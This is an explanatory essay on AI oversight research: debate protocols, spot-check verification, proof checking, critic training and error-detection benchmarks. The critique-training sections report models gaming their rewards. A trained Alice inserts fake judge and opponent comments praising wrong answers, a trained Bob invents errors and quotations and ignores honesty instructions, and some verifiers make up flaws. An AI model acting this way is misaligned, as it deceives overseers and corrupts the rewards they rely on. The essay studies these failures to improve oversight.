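### From a wrong conclusion to a false leaf

The completeness theorem shows that an honest Alice wins every debate, whatever Bob does, if the question has a suitable tree. She must be able to find the subclaims in that tree and answer each one correctly, and no split may have a sensitivity above ρ once she fills in the true answers. The proof is that her answers are consistent, her splits pass the check, and the human agrees with her at the leaf. If splitting a claim takes her time T<sub>D</sub> and answering a subclaim takes time T, her work grows in proportion to d(T<sub>D</sub> + qT), and she never has to write out the branches that Bob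 doesn't pick.

If Alice's answer to the main question is wrong, the soundness theorem guarantees that she loses with probability at least 1/ρ<sup>d</sup>, whatever strategy she uses.

If a wrong answer has passed both checks, at least one of Alice's answers to the subclaims must be wrong, because correct answers would have implied the correct verdict. Reversing exactly the wrong ones would make the whole list correct and change the verdict, so they form a sensitive block, even though nobody in the debate knows which ones they are. Bob's weights on any sensitive block add up to at least 1, and all his weights together add up to at most ρ, so his chance of picking a wrong answer is at least 1/ρ. If he does, Alice must defend that answer one level down, where the same reasoning applies.

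Suppose Alice's tree has 99 subclaims per split, two levels and a sensitivity limit of 4. A wrong answer loses each debate with probability at least 1/16, so 47 debates give at least a 95% chance of catching it. Those debates need at most 47 human judgements, although the tree has 9,801 leaves. In a tree of that size with a single false leaf, blind descent would succeed once in 9,801 attempts on average and would need more than 29,000 debates to reach 95%.

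Most of this improvement comes from restricting the arguments Alice can make, not from Bob's choice of probabilities. If she falsely claims a two-thirds majority at both levels, at least 17 of the 99 answers are wrong at each split on the way down. Even an opponent who picked uniformly among the 99 answers at each split would reach a false leaf about once in 34 debates. Bob's weights roughly double that chance. If a single false leaf could overturn the conclusion, every split would have a sensitivity of 99, and his weights would give him no advantage over guessing.

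The advantage over checking every leaf grows with depth. With five levels, the tree has about 9.5 billion leaves, and 3,067 debates are enough for a 95% chance. In the earlier example, blind guessing needed as many debates for a tree with 1,024 leaves. But 3,067 human judgements is still a lot for one question. Li and colleagues describe this as a trade-off between allowing sensitive arguments and limiting the computation needed to verify them.

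The overseer has to limit depth as well as sensitivity. In the RSA-2048 example, the dishonest debater can pass every sensitivity check, because a claim that splits into two ranges has a sensitivity of only 2. But she needs about a thousand splits to reach a range that a human can check, and the guaranteed chance of catching her is then 1 in 2<sup>1000</sup>. Stopping after ten splits would raise that chance to 1 in 1,024 but leave ranges far too large to check. The same limits exclude an honest debater whose proof is long and has no spare steps. Barnes's complaint about prover-estimator debate applies here too, since the protocol doesn't distinguish that honest argument from an obfuscated one.

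The new protocol removes two weaknesses of prover-estimator debate. Its guarantee holds on every question, and each side has a good strategy that doesn't depend on what the other does. Li and colleagues report no training experiments.

### What the overseer learns from a lost debate

If Alice loses because her split is too sensitive, the overseer hasn't seen anything false. The argument may still be sound, so the loss counts only as non-acceptance.

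If Alice loses at a leaf, the human has checked a particular claim and seen it fail. This locates a flaw in her argument but doesn't prove that her main conclusion is false. Suppose Alice correctly says that most papers support the assumption, but one of the 66 she cites is bad. In a debate with a single split, Bob will pick that paper one time in 66, and Alice will lose even though the other 65 papers are still a majority.

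The overseer judges the conclusion by how often Alice loses. In the two-level example, an Alice with a wrong answer loses at least one debate in 16 on average. If the overseer starts with even odds that the answer is wrong and an honest Alice never loses, 47 debates without a loss lower the chance of a wrong answer to below 5%.

The soundness theorem doesn't guarantee that Bob will find every flaw. A false leaf that can't change the conclusion may remain hidden through many debates, and finding one bad paper doesn't identify the other 16. The theorem also guarantees nothing about errors that cancel out, like those in the database example.

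The theorems also assume that the human never makes a mistake. If people wrongly reject 1% of true leaves, an honest Alice has about a 38% chance of losing at least one of 47 debates. The problem is worse with five levels, because the guaranteed rate of catching a wrong answer is only 1 in 1,024, well below the rate of human error. Other people can recheck the specific claim that decided each loss, but this doesn't help much if they all share the same misconception.

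### Why detection costs as much as location

Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol can do much better if it can learn about human judgement only by asking questions. This holds even if an honest Bob helps the overseer, she sees the whole tree, she can talk to Alice as much as she likes, and she can choose each question based on earlier answers.

Suppose every split has a sensitivity of at least ρ and each leaf contains a different question. The overseer and Bob must then ask at least (1 − 2ε)ρ<sup>d</sup> questions to decide the main claim correctly with probability at least 1 − ε, whatever the human's answers would be. With ρ = 4, two levels (d = 2) and 95% reliability (ε = 0.05), they must ask at least 15 questions, and the protocol uses 47.

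To see why, suppose a claim needs all of its 100 steps, and they all hold. If the overseer asks ten questions, at least one step has at most a 10% chance of being asked about. Now suppose instead that only that step is false. The claim is then false too, but at least 90% of the time the overseer gets the same answers as before and reaches the same verdict. Talking to Alice doesn't help, because Alice can say the same things in both cases.

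The general proof replaces the single step with a sensitive block. No matter how the overseer spreads her questions over the subclaims, some sensitive block gets at most a 1/ρ share of them. The same is true within each subclaim of that block, so after d levels, some set of leaves that can overturn the conclusion gets at most a 1/ρ<sup>d</sup> share of her questions.

This lower bound holds even if the overseer only has to decide whether the main claim is true, without pointing to a false leaf. The protocol finds a false leaf using the same order of questions, ρ<sup>d</sup>. Under these assumptions, detection therefore takes no fewer questions than location, apart from a constant factor.

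To detect a flaw with less work, the overseer needs some other way to learn that the conclusion is false, such as the totals in the database example or the primality test for RSA-2048. The lower bound doesn't cover either case, because it assumes that all of the overseer's evidence comes from checking the leaves of the argument.

The bound is consistent with doubly-efficient debate, where the judge asks a human at most one question. Li and colleagues count Bob's questions as well as the judge's, including his predictions of human answers, and in that protocol Bob has already searched the whole tree.

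The bound also applies to one particular tree. A more robust argument for the same claim may take less work to check, which gives an honest Alice a reason to look for one. Li and colleagues suggest that a better protocol might exploit Bob's ability to solve the same problems as Alice, or use something about how humans judge instead of treating them as a black box. The classical proof methods that avoid such limits would require something like reading the code that implements human judgement, which they consider implausible.

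### Spot checks without an opponent

Bob's part is so mechanical that the judge could play it herself, so the overseer may not need a second AI system. Chen, Kalai and Xi remove the second system in *How to Avoid Debate* (July 2026). They object that debate requires two systems with equal abilities and the right incentives, one of which must be truthful.

But a single untrusted system can't prove everything. Barbara, Chiesa and Guan (2025) prove in *Relativized Succinct Arguments in the ROM do not Exist* that no general method gives short, checkable arguments for computations that consult a random function. As Chen and colleagues explain, a computation's result may depend on every answer from that function being correct, and the verifier would then have to check them all. A verifier faces the same difficulty with a claim that depends on all of its steps.

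Chen and colleagues therefore assume that the computation is robust. A computation is ε-robust if its result stays the same when at most a fraction ε of the answers it receives are wrong. In their simplest protocol for this case:

1. Alice carries out the whole computation and records every question to the human and every answer. She sends a short fingerprint of this record, so she can't change it later.
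2. She gives a short cryptographic proof that the computation produces her result when it uses the recorded answers.
3. The verifier picks entries at random, and Alice reveals them. The human checks whether the answers are right.

The random checks will probably find a wrong answer if more than a fraction ε of the answers are wrong, and the result is still correct if fewer are. The number of checks is proportional to 1/ε and doesn't depend on the length of the record. For ε = 5%, 59 checks give a 95% chance of finding an error, as in the earlier example of random checking. A failed check also locates a wrong answer, but if Alice can't produce a valid proof in the second step, the verifier rejects her claim without locating an error.

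This protocol is secure only against systems with limited computing power, since a system with unlimited power could break the cryptography. Chen and colleagues also give a version that is secure against any system, but it requires more rounds. When later questions depend on earlier answers, the number of human judgements it needs also grows with the number of layers of dependent questions.

Li and colleagues point out that robustness is a special case of low sensitivity, in which the verifier gives every answer the same weight. Equal weights can make an error harder to find. In the example of the dataset and ten analyses, one wrong answer out of eleven can overturn the claim, so a verifier using equal weights may have only a one in eleven chance of finding the error. Bob's unequal weights gave him at least a one in three chance.

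The single-prover version requires the verifier to have a description of the whole computation at the start, and Alice must carry all of it out. In the October protocol, Alice can make up the tree as she goes and answer only the subclaims along one path. Chen and colleagues leave open what to do when the overseer has no description of how to perform the task, which is common when the AI system is more capable than the people supervising it.

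They argue that robustness is a natural assumption because people make mistakes, and a result that changes with every mistake isn't very meaningful. They suggest creating robustness through redundancy, for example by asking several people the same question and taking the majority answer. This protects against human slips, but a single step can still decide the result. Suppose a claim needs 100 steps, and five people judge each one. Alice can now misreport a step by falsifying three answers out of 500, or 0.6%, whereas without the redundancy she would have had to falsify one in 100. By this measure, redundancy has made the computation less robust. Chen and colleagues leave it to experiments to determine which real oversight tasks are robust enough.

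#### One question that detects without locating

A second protocol in the same paper drops the robustness assumption and instead assumes that the black box computes a low-degree polynomial. Alice commits to one polynomial that encodes all the questions and another that encodes all the answers, and proves that these answers lead to her result. The verifier then picks a random point and checks, with a single question to the box, whether the two polynomials match there. Two different low-degree polynomials agree at relatively few points, so if any of Alice's answers are wrong, the check will almost certainly fail.

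Here the overseer can detect an error by asking one question, but can't locate it. The random point usually doesn't correspond to any step of the computation, so a failed check shows that Alice's record isn't what an honest system would have produced, but not which answer is wrong. The lower bound of Li and colleagues doesn't rule out this one-question check, because it applies to a box that can change its answer to one question without changing any others, which a low-degree polynomial can't do.

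A standard mathematical conversion can put a database in this form, but nobody has shown that human judgement can be put in it too. The protocol is therefore better suited to checking how an AI system uses records than how it relies on people's opinions.

### Mathematical proofs, where every step counts

Li and colleagues defend the sensitivity limit as a natural restriction. They think people should be very suspicious of an argument that depends heavily on individual pieces of evidence when each piece rests on fuzzy human judgement. Mathematical proofs are a hard test of this view, because a single false step can invalidate a proof, yet people trust proofs more than almost any other kind of argument.

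The suspicion has some merit even in mathematics. Viteri and DeDeo (2020), in *Explosive Proofs of Mathematical Truths*, calculate that if each step has a one in 1,000 chance of being wrong, a proof with more than 700 steps is more likely to have failed than not. They attribute mathematicians' confidence to the structure of real proofs, having studied 48 computer-assisted proofs and four written by people. These proofs reuse the same claims in many places, so several routes connect any two claims, rather than a single chain. The proofs also fall into modules, which limit how far the effects of a mistake spread.

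In their model of how people form beliefs, confidence in a theorem also strengthens confidence in the steps leading to it. They represent Andrew Wiles's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem as a network of 142 claims. At a 1% error rate per step, the model gives an average belief in the theorem of about 94%, while a simple chain of 142 steps with the same error rate would have only a 24% chance of containing no errors.

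This explains why mathematicians are confident, but it gives an overseer little protection from a dishonest AI system. Viteri and DeDeo note that the same kind of model can describe false beliefs as well as true ones. Backward support is especially risky, because a plausible conclusion would make the overseer less suspicious of the steps behind it. The model also doesn't produce this jump in confidence for chains or tree-like arguments, and debate protocols work with trees.

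Independent proofs help against accidental errors much more than against lies. If each step has a one in 1,000 chance of being wrong, a proof of 100 steps contains an error about 9.5% of the time. If a theorem has two such proofs and their errors are independent, both contain an error about 0.9% of the time. But a dishonest Alice can put one false step in each proof. Two of the 200 steps are then false, so checking one at random has a one in 100 chance of finding a false step. That chance is the same with a single proof, and the sensitivity is 100 in both cases.

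The October protocol still allows some mathematical proofs. A claim that needs all four of its subclaims has a sensitivity of 4, so it passes a limit of 4. Alice can therefore get a proof with 1,024 essential steps past the limit by arranging it as a tree with five levels and four subclaims per split. But the overseer then needs 3,067 debates for a 95% chance of finding a single false step, when she could have checked all 1,024 steps herself. If Alice instead lists 99 essential steps in one split, she loses immediately. The limit can therefore reject a shorter proof and pass a longer one because of how Alice arranged them.

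Formal proofs avoid the problem in another way, by spelling out every step in a language that a computer can check. According to *A New Style of Proof for Mathematics Organized as a Network of Axiomatic Theories*, a 2018 paper on formal proof, traditional proofs may contain mistakes that even their intended readers don't easily notice, while software can check a formal proof on its own. The overseer doesn't need to sample steps, because the computer checks every line and would catch one false step among a million. High sensitivity therefore does no harm when checking is exact and takes little effort.

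Most published proofs are informal. In *Correctness, Artificial Intelligence, and the Epistemic Value of Mathematical Proof*, Weatherall and Wolfson (2026) discuss the common view that an informal proof is correct if mathematicians could turn it into a formal proof with enough work. They report that Avigad, a prominent defender of this view, thinks the work may include filling gaps and correcting errors. A false step in an informal proof may therefore be repairable, and the theorem may still hold. But the repair takes expertise that the overseer may not have, and if a dishonest AI system wrote the proof, she can't assume that a repair exists.

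Li and colleagues' suspicion is therefore reasonable for long informal proofs from an untrusted system, though it doesn't show that any particular proof is wrong. The suspicion doesn't apply to formal proofs, because their steps don't rest on fuzzy judgement. People must still judge whether the formal statement expresses the claim they care about, and in mathematics experts can usually agree on this. For a claim such as "this software change is safe to deploy", experts may not agree on any formal statement, and the overseer would again have to weigh evidence that rests on human judgement.

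## Critique training: rewarding the verdict or rewarding the error pointed out

An overseer reviewing an informal proof or a software change can also ask a second AI system, the critic, to write down what is wrong with it. Unlike the debate protocols, this method has no theorem that limits what a dishonest author can get away with. How far the overseer can rely on the critic depends on its training, especially on whether it is rewarded for a correct verdict, for correctly identifying the error, or for both.

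### A correct verdict with an invented error

Suppose a cyclist rides 60 km at 30 km/h and returns by the same road at 20 km/h. An AI system works out her average speed:

1. The way out takes 2 hours.
2. The way back takes 3 hours.
3. The whole trip is 120 km.
4. The average speed is halfway between 30 and 20, so it is 25 km/h.

The answer is wrong, because 120 km in 5 hours is 24 km/h. The error is in line 4. A critic's reward for reviewing this solution depends on what its trainers check:

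| What the critic writes | Reward if trainers check only the verdict | Reward if they also check the named error |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong, because line 4 averages the two speeds | 1 | 1 |
| Wrong, because the way back in line 2 takes 4 hours | 1 | 0 |
| Wrong, but I can't find the error | 1 | 0 |
| Right | 0 | 0 |

If only the verdict is rewarded, a critic that blames line 2 gets the same reward as one that correctly blames line 4. An overseer who trusts the first critic will change a correct line and keep the faulty one. Training on verdicts may still teach a critic to find real errors, since finding one is a good way to reach the right verdict, but the critic can get the reward without finding one.

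Checking the error a critic names removes the reward for inventing one. But a critic that honestly says a solution is wrong when it can't find the error also gets no reward, so it does better to guess a line. Trainers can't check only the named error, because a critic could then earn its reward by pointing out a spelling mistake in a correct solution.

A critic trained only on verdicts can still help an overseer tell whether a solution is flawed. Its verdict is evidence, unlike a debater's bare claim of an error, because the critic loses its reward when it calls a sound solution flawed. Suppose half of all solutions are flawed, and the critic judges 90% of the sound ones and 90% of the flawed ones correctly. A verdict of "flawed" then raises the probability of a flaw from 50% to 90%, even if the error the critic names isn't there. But somebody has to know the right verdicts to train such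 a critic and to measure its accuracy.

### Earlier work, 2022 to 2024

*Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022) gave researchers a way to describe this problem by measuring separately whether a model can detect a flaw and whether it can state it. Suppose a model recognises 90 out of 100 flawed summaries as flawed, but can write a critique that a human checker confirms for only 60 of those 90. The other 30 make up the gap between discriminating and critiquing, because the model can tell that they are flawed but doesn't state the flaw. It may be unable to put what it has learned into words, or its training may have given it no reason to. Either way, the model could help an overseer detect that those 30 summaries are flawed, but not locate the flaws.

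OpenAI's CriticGPT, from 2024, critiqued computer code and faced a trade-off between finding more real bugs and reporting fewer false ones. A critic can usually identify many possible bugs, some more likely than others. If a program has four bugs, a critic that reports only the three most likely candidates might find two real bugs and report one false one. If it reports twenty, it might find all four but also report sixteen false ones. The longer list is better for an overseer who can check each item in a minute, but less helpful to one who has time to check only three.

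Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, summarise earlier research on critiques written by models. These critiques helped people find flaws in summaries and code, though critics sometimes made up problems. Larger models were better critics, but their outputs were harder to criticise. These findings alone therefore leave it unclear whether critics will keep up with the systems they review.

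### Checking that the named error exists

The Chinese company DeepSeek dealt with invented errors while training a model to grade mathematical proofs. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, call this model the verifier. It reads a proof, summarises any problems and gives a score:

- 1 for a complete and rigorous proof
- 0.5 for a proof with sound logic but minor errors or missing details
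- 0 for a proof with a fatal error or a critical gap

The researchers collected 17,503 competition problems, had a model write proofs, and asked mathematicians to score a sample of the proofs. At first, if the verifier used the required format, its reward was 1 minus the difference between its score and the mathematician's.

Suppose a proof deserves a 0 because step four divides by zero. A verifier that gives it a 0 but blames a nonexistent mistake in step seven earns the full reward. One that notices the division by zero but considers it minor and gives the proof 0.5 earns half as much, even though its critique is better.

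As Shao and colleagues point out, the weakness concerns flawed proofs, where the verifier can predict the right score and make up the reasons. If the proof is sound, a verifier that invents a serious problem will usually give too low a score and lose reward.

The researchers added a second model, the meta-verifier, which reads the proof along with the verifier's analysis. It judges whether the problems the analysis reports are real and whether they justify the score. Mathematicians graded a set of analyses by the same criteria, and the researchers trained the meta-verifier to match those grades. They then multiplied the verifier's original reward by the meta-verifier's grade. If the meta-verifier gives the analysis a 0 because the mistake in step seven is invented, the verifier gets no reward, even though its score was right.

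On proofs held back from training, the average grade for the verifier's analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while its scores stayed equally accurate. Measuring only the accuracy of the scores would have missed this improvement in its reasoning. But the meta-verifier awarded these grades, and the verifier had been trained to raise them, so some of the increase may come from analyses that the meta-verifier grades higher but that are no more truthful.

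The design depends on errors being easier to confirm than to find. Shao and colleagues say they are, and that models also need fewer examples to learn to confirm them. A human overseer gets the same advantage when a critic points to a specific step, as long as she can understand that step.

#### What happens to flaws that nobody finds

The researchers later used the two kinds of checking to label new proofs without mathematicians. The verifier wrote several independent analyses of each proof. For every analysis that reported a problem, the researchers ran meta-verification repeatedly and took a vote of the results. If the vote upheld enough of the analyses that gave the lowest score, the proof received that score. If no analysis found a genuine problem, the proof received a 1. The researchers discarded the remaining proofs or sent them to experts. In the last two rounds of training, this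 procedure replaced human labelling entirely, and Shao and colleagues report that its labels agreed well with expert judgement.

This method is weak against obfuscated arguments because a flawed proof enters the training data as correct if the verifier never finds its error. Running more analyses helps only if each one has some chance of finding the error.

DeepSeek also trained a model to write proofs, with the verifier's score as its reward. When asked to assess its own proofs, the model tended to call them correct even where the verifier easily found flaws. The researchers therefore gave the proof a weight of 0.76 in the reward and the model's assessment of it 0.24. A model that writes a worthless proof receives 0.24 if it accurately explains why the proof fails, and nothing if it calls the proof perfect.

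The resulting system solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam competition for undergraduates, where the best human score was 90. Mathematicians checked its proofs. For the hardest problems, the system began with 64 proofs and revised them until one passed 64 separate checks, for at most 16 rounds.

Passing 64 checks is weaker evidence than it may appear. Suppose each check has an independent 5% chance of catching a subtle flaw in a proof. The proof will pass all 64 checks about 4% of the time. If all 64 proofs in the starting pool have a flaw like this, at least one will pass about 91% of the time, and the system will then stop and present that proof. If the verifier can't recognise the flaw at all, every such proof will pass.

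In the competitions, this doesn't seem to have happened. The correct proofs passed all 64 checks, and when the system failed to solve a problem, it could usually identify the real faults in its attempt. These results are good evidence that a model can learn to find errors in competition proofs. They are weaker evidence about a dishonest author, because the training rewarded the proof writer only for satisfying the verifier, not for hiding errors from mathematicians.

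### A critic paid to win

DeepSeek's method began with scores from experts, which an overseer won't have for questions nobody can answer. Debate training doesn't need these scores, because the critic's reward comes from persuading a judge. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) tested it at Google DeepMind in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. In RLAIF (reinforcement learning from AI feedback), one model's judgements provide the reward for training another, and reward hacking means exploiting errors in those judgements instead of doing the task better.

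One model, similar to Gemini 2.5 Flash, played two roles. As Alice, it wrote a solution to a competition-style mathematics problem, and as Bob, it criticised that solution. A judge then voted eight times on whether Alice's final answer was right. Alice's reward was the share of votes in her favour and Bob's was the rest, so six votes for Alice gave her 0.75 and him 0.25. The judge was the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which the researchers never updated. On its own, it could solve about 67% of the problems. The model in training started slightly below that level and soon overtook it.

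The researchers compared this set-up with training against the same judge without Bob, and with training in which a program compared Alice's answers with the known solutions:

| Source of Alice's reward | Training runs | Peak accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 3 | 72.6% |
| Judge who also reads Bob's critique | 4 | 74.7% |
| Known solutions | 1 | 77.3% |

Bob's critiques closed about 45% of the gap between training with a judge and training with known solutions. The gain is only about two percentage points, and Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that counting several attempts at one problem as independent makes it look more certain than it is.

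The difference after the peak matters more. Without Bob, Alice's accuracy fell as training continued, while her reward kept rising. With Bob, her accuracy stayed near its peak. An overseer without known answers to check against can't tell when accuracy has peaked, so she can't stop training at that point.

The judge's verdicts show the same pattern. The researchers used the Matthews correlation coefficient to measure how well the verdicts matched the truth, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance. The coefficient declined steadily without Bob but remained stable for much longer with him.

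One reason is that Alice had learned to fake the judge's approval. When training without Bob was 30% complete, about 90% of her solutions included passages impersonating the judge or an opponent, and by 60% almost all did. In one example, she gave a wrong answer to a counting problem and added made-up comments from the judge and an opponent praising her logic, and the real judge accepted the answer. Late in training with a real Bob, she no longer wrote such passages, but she still took unjustified shortcuts and sometimes declared a problem faulty.

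#### Why Bob needed a word limit

In early experiments without a length limit, Bob's critiques grew much longer and he won on almost every problem, because the judge favoured longer text. A penalty for exceeding 50, 100 or 150 words kept the game balanced, but it also stopped Bob from fully explaining subtle errors. Kenton and colleagues think a critic trained through debate will probably learn to exploit the judge unless something restricts it.

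They describe a concurrent experiment in which this happened. The model, Qwen3-30B, could already solve most of the problems at the start, so the researchers limited its private reasoning to 768 tokens (words or parts of words). Alice's accuracy rose during training, but Bob learned to win with spurious critiques, and exploitation of the judge got worse. The Google experiment used harder problems and more capable models, which may explain why its judge was exploited less, but nobody has isolated the cause.

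Training clearly had an effect in the Google experiment, but it had little effect when Guan and Hou tried to train much smaller models on prover-estimator debate. Kenton and colleagues matched earlier versions of each player against later ones and found that Bob improved for roughly the first quarter of training and Alice for about the first 40%.

### Whether Bob's critiques were true

The judge ruled on Alice's final answer, not on her reasoning or on Bob's critique. If the judge rules correctly, Bob's reward is therefore the same whether or not the error he names is real:

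| Alice's final answer | Bob's critique | Bob's reward |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Names a real error | 1 |
| Wrong | Invents an error | 1 |
| Right | Names a real gap in her reasoning | 0 |
| Right | Invents an error | 0 |

Telling the truth helps Bob only when it makes the judge more likely to rule for him. Debate relies on the conjecture that pointing out a real error gives him an advantage because the judge can confirm it. He loses that advantage if the judge doesn't check.

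The rule also makes the judge's job harder. Once the judge has found a false step in Alice's reasoning, it still has to work out whether her final answer is right, which may mean solving the problem. Kenton and colleagues recognise that this removes some of the benefit theorists expect from debate, where the judge needs to examine only one small step.

The paper doesn't report how often Bob's critiques were true, but it describes his behaviour from transcripts analysed partly by automated means. With the standard judge, he often correctly pointed out steps that Alice had skipped or left unjustified. He also quibbled over the wording of problems, which won him some of the judge's votes but rarely a majority. Early in training he frequently conceded that a solution was correct. By the end he seldom did, even when told to be honest and confirm correct solutions, because his reward overrode those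 instructions.

Bob became much less truthful when the researchers weakened the judge by switching off its private reasoning and limiting its response to fewer than 50 words. He mostly bluffed, making up quotations from Alice's solution and falsely accusing her of misreading the problem, and the judge often believed him. Most of his valid critiques caught copying mistakes.

Letting Alice reply made this weak judge more reliable, and her accuracy came close to its level with the standard judge. But she used her reply to attack Bob in capital letters and accusatory language, so the better verdicts did not come from a more honest exchange.

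In another test, the researchers told Bob to mislead the weak judge by defending wrong answers and attacking right ones. Bob still invented arithmetic errors after training, and the judge's verdicts were worse. Alice's accuracy still improved about as much as it did with an ordinary Bob. This kind of training may be acceptable to someone who will use only Alice's answers, but it is of little use to an overseer who wants to learn from Bob's critiques what is wrong with a solution.

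#### A real error and an invented one

Two of the published transcripts show how alike true and false critiques can look. In the first, Alice had to find the smallest value of an expression, which she reduced to finding the smallest possible sum of three positive numbers whose product is 1, under one further condition. Her answer for this sum was about 3.62. Bob replied that no three such numbers could produce it. The judge confirmed this with a short calculation. It found that the three numbers would all have to be equal, which would make their sum 3, and ruled against Alice.

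In the other transcript, Alice correctly found the two values of x that make three expressions a geometric sequence, in which each term is the previous one multiplied by a fixed number. Bob claimed she contradicted herself when she ruled out x = 1. The judge worked out the terms for x = 1, which are 0, 1 and 2/3. No number multiplied by 0 gives 1, so Alice was right to rule out x = 1, and she won.

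Both times, Bob said he had found the "single, outcome-changing error", a phrase from his instructions. The judge could not have told the real error from the invented one by how confident Bob sounded, so it had to do the calculations. Kenton and colleagues picked these transcripts as illustrations, so we can't infer from them how often the judge succeeded.

#### Knowing the verdict and convincing the judge

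The researchers also trained Bob on a fixed set of solutions whose correct verdicts they knew. He learned to tell right answers from wrong ones reasonably well when they rewarded him for giving the correct verdict himself, but he improved only slowly when they rewarded him for leading the judge to it.

This resembles the gap between discriminating and critiquing, since Bob could recognise wrong answers but had trouble passing this knowledge on. However, Kenton and colleagues suggest that the cause could lie with the judge, whose verdicts may have been too noisy for Bob to learn from or too hard to change. They did not study the critiques from these runs in detail, so it is unknown whether the Bob that gave good verdicts also named real errors.

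### When a judge benefits from a critic

In the experiments by Elasky and colleagues, one model proposed an answer and argued for it, and a critic that had not been trained to win said whether it agreed and why. A weaker judge then labelled the answer right or wrong. The baseline was consultancy, in which the judge hears only from the proposer.

The tasks were 976 programming problems and 120 logic puzzles about patterns in coloured grids. The judge could see the whole problem and the proposed answer, so the critic had no hidden evidence to reveal. Earlier studies had found little benefit from debate in this kind of setting.

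The researchers scored the judge's labels with macro-F1, a measure from 0 to 100 that gives equal weight to right and wrong answers. They also reviewed a selection of the judge's correct verdicts to see how often it had worked through the problem itself instead of repeating what the other models had told it:

| Proposer and critic | Judge | Task | Gain in macro-F1 from the critic | Judge checked for itself, without critic | Judge checked for itself, with critic |
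|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 14.0 | 99% | 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | 14.0 | 88% | 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Logic | 15.7 | 100% | 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | Code | 1.4 | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 | 67% | 53% |

The critic helped in the first three pairings and made no significant difference in the last two. Elasky and colleagues conclude that a critic helps when it is better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and when the judge treats the critique as a claim to check. In the last two pairings, the critic was about as accurate as the judge alone, and the judge checked less once it had a critique to summarise.

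This account is plausible, but it rests on only five pairings, and in each of them the two conditions either both held or both failed, so the data can't show whether either alone would be enough. The size of the effect also depends on the judge's prompt. With a simpler one, the gain in the first pairing fell from 14.0 to 7.3 points.

*When does debate help a weak judge?*, a post by Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal about the same research, rewritten in June 2026, describes the condition as a judge above a certain level of capability. How well a judge solves the problems alone can't be the measure of that level across both tasks. Claude Opus 4.5 solved only 29% of the logic puzzles and Gemini 3 Flash only 12.5%, yet both benefited from a critic as judges. The judge gpt-oss-20B solved 59% of the programming problems and did not benefit. A judge's willingness to check a critique fits the results better.

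Most of the benefit came from judges rejecting wrong answers they would otherwise have accepted. In the three successful pairings, the share of wrong answers that judges accepted fell by 7 to 10 percentage points, while they rejected right answers about as often as before. If the labels are used as training rewards, this is the more valuable improvement, because accepting a wrong answer teaches a model to repeat it.

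When the critics made mistakes, they mostly failed to object to wrong answers. They invented objections less often, especially in the logic puzzles. Bob behaved very differently after training. The comparison is rough because the tasks and models differ, but it suggests that critics invent errors largely because their reward depends on winning. Since these critics rarely invented objections, the proposer had little to rebut, which may explain why its replies added nothing here, although such replies had helped the weak judge in the Google experiment.

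Some of the useful critiques showed that there was an error without locating it. For a programming problem, a critic could supply an input for which the program gives the wrong output. The judge can work through that case and see that the program is faulty without learning which line is wrong. This counterexample serves the same purpose as the mismatched totals in the database example, and the critic can supply it without understanding how the program went wrong.

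### What an overseer can rely on

There is no proof that a trained critic will report the errors in a flawed argument, so critique alone guarantees neither that a flaw will be detected nor that it will be located. Its value depends on what the overseer can check.

If the critic points to line 4 of the cyclist's calculation and the overseer checks it and sees that it is wrong, she has located an error. Her own check is the evidence, so it doesn't matter how the critic was rewarded or whether it is honest. A dishonest critic can waste her time with invented errors, but she will find that those lines are right if she checks them correctly.

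The critic can, however, stay silent or name only harmless mistakes. If it names three errors and an overseer finds that none of them is real, the overseer learns that those three lines are fine but very little about the rest of the argument. Serious errors are more likely to go unreported when the author and critic share weaknesses. In DeepSeek's final system, one model wrote the proofs and checked them, and in Google's experiment, one model played both Alice and Bob. Such a model may miss the same error in both roles.

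When the overseer can check neither the named error nor a counterexample, they can rely only on the critic's record. A record of correct verdicts can justify treating a new verdict as evidence of a flaw, as with the critic that is right 90% of the time. But the record applies only on average, to questions like those it was measured on, and it doesn't show whether the named errors were real. For questions that no expert can settle, nobody can compile even a record of correct verdicts.

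## How well models detect errors and how well they locate them

Researchers have compiled such records for questions that experts can settle. They give a model solutions, proofs or papers with known errors, and compare its verdicts and the steps it names with the known answers. Some tests score both detecting and locating errors on the same material, so they show how often a model that recognises a flawed argument can also point to the flaw.

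### What the scores measure

Suppose a test contains 100 sound solutions and 100 flawed ones, and a model rejects 90 of the flawed ones and 20 of the sound ones. Its recall, the share of flawed solutions it rejects, is 90%. Its precision, the share of its rejections that are right, is 90 out of 110, or 82%. Precision depends on how common flaws are. If the test had 900 sound solutions instead of 100, the same model would reject 180 of them, and only a third of its rejections would be right.

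Balanced accuracy doesn't depend on this mix. It is the average of the model's accuracy on flawed solutions and its accuracy on sound ones, here 90% and 80%, which gives 85%. A model that rejects everything is right about every flawed solution and wrong about every sound one, so it scores 50%, the same as tossing a coin.

Guessing is less likely to locate an error than to detect one. A model that guesses which of n steps is wrong has a 1/n chance of being right, or 11% for a nine-step solution.

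Location scores can mislead when the test includes sound solutions, for which the right answer is "no error". A model that always gives this answer never locates an error, but its balanced accuracy, the mean of its accuracies on flawed and sound solutions, is 50%. Some researchers therefore also report the harmonic mean of the two accuracies, which is zero if either of them is zero.

### The first tests, 2023 and 2024

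For *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them*, Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues (2023) collected 2,186 pieces of step-by-step reasoning that Google's PaLM 2 wrote for five simple tasks, such as sorting words and doing arithmetic. In four of the tasks, people without special expertise marked PaLM 2's first mistake and agreed almost perfectly. A program did most of the marking in the fifth. GPT-4, the best model tested, named the right step, or correctly said there was no mistake, in only 53% of cases.

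In one example, PaLM 2 had to put four words in alphabetical order. It left out "hypochlorite" in its fourth step but still gave all four words in the right order at the end, so the argument was flawed even though its conclusion was true.

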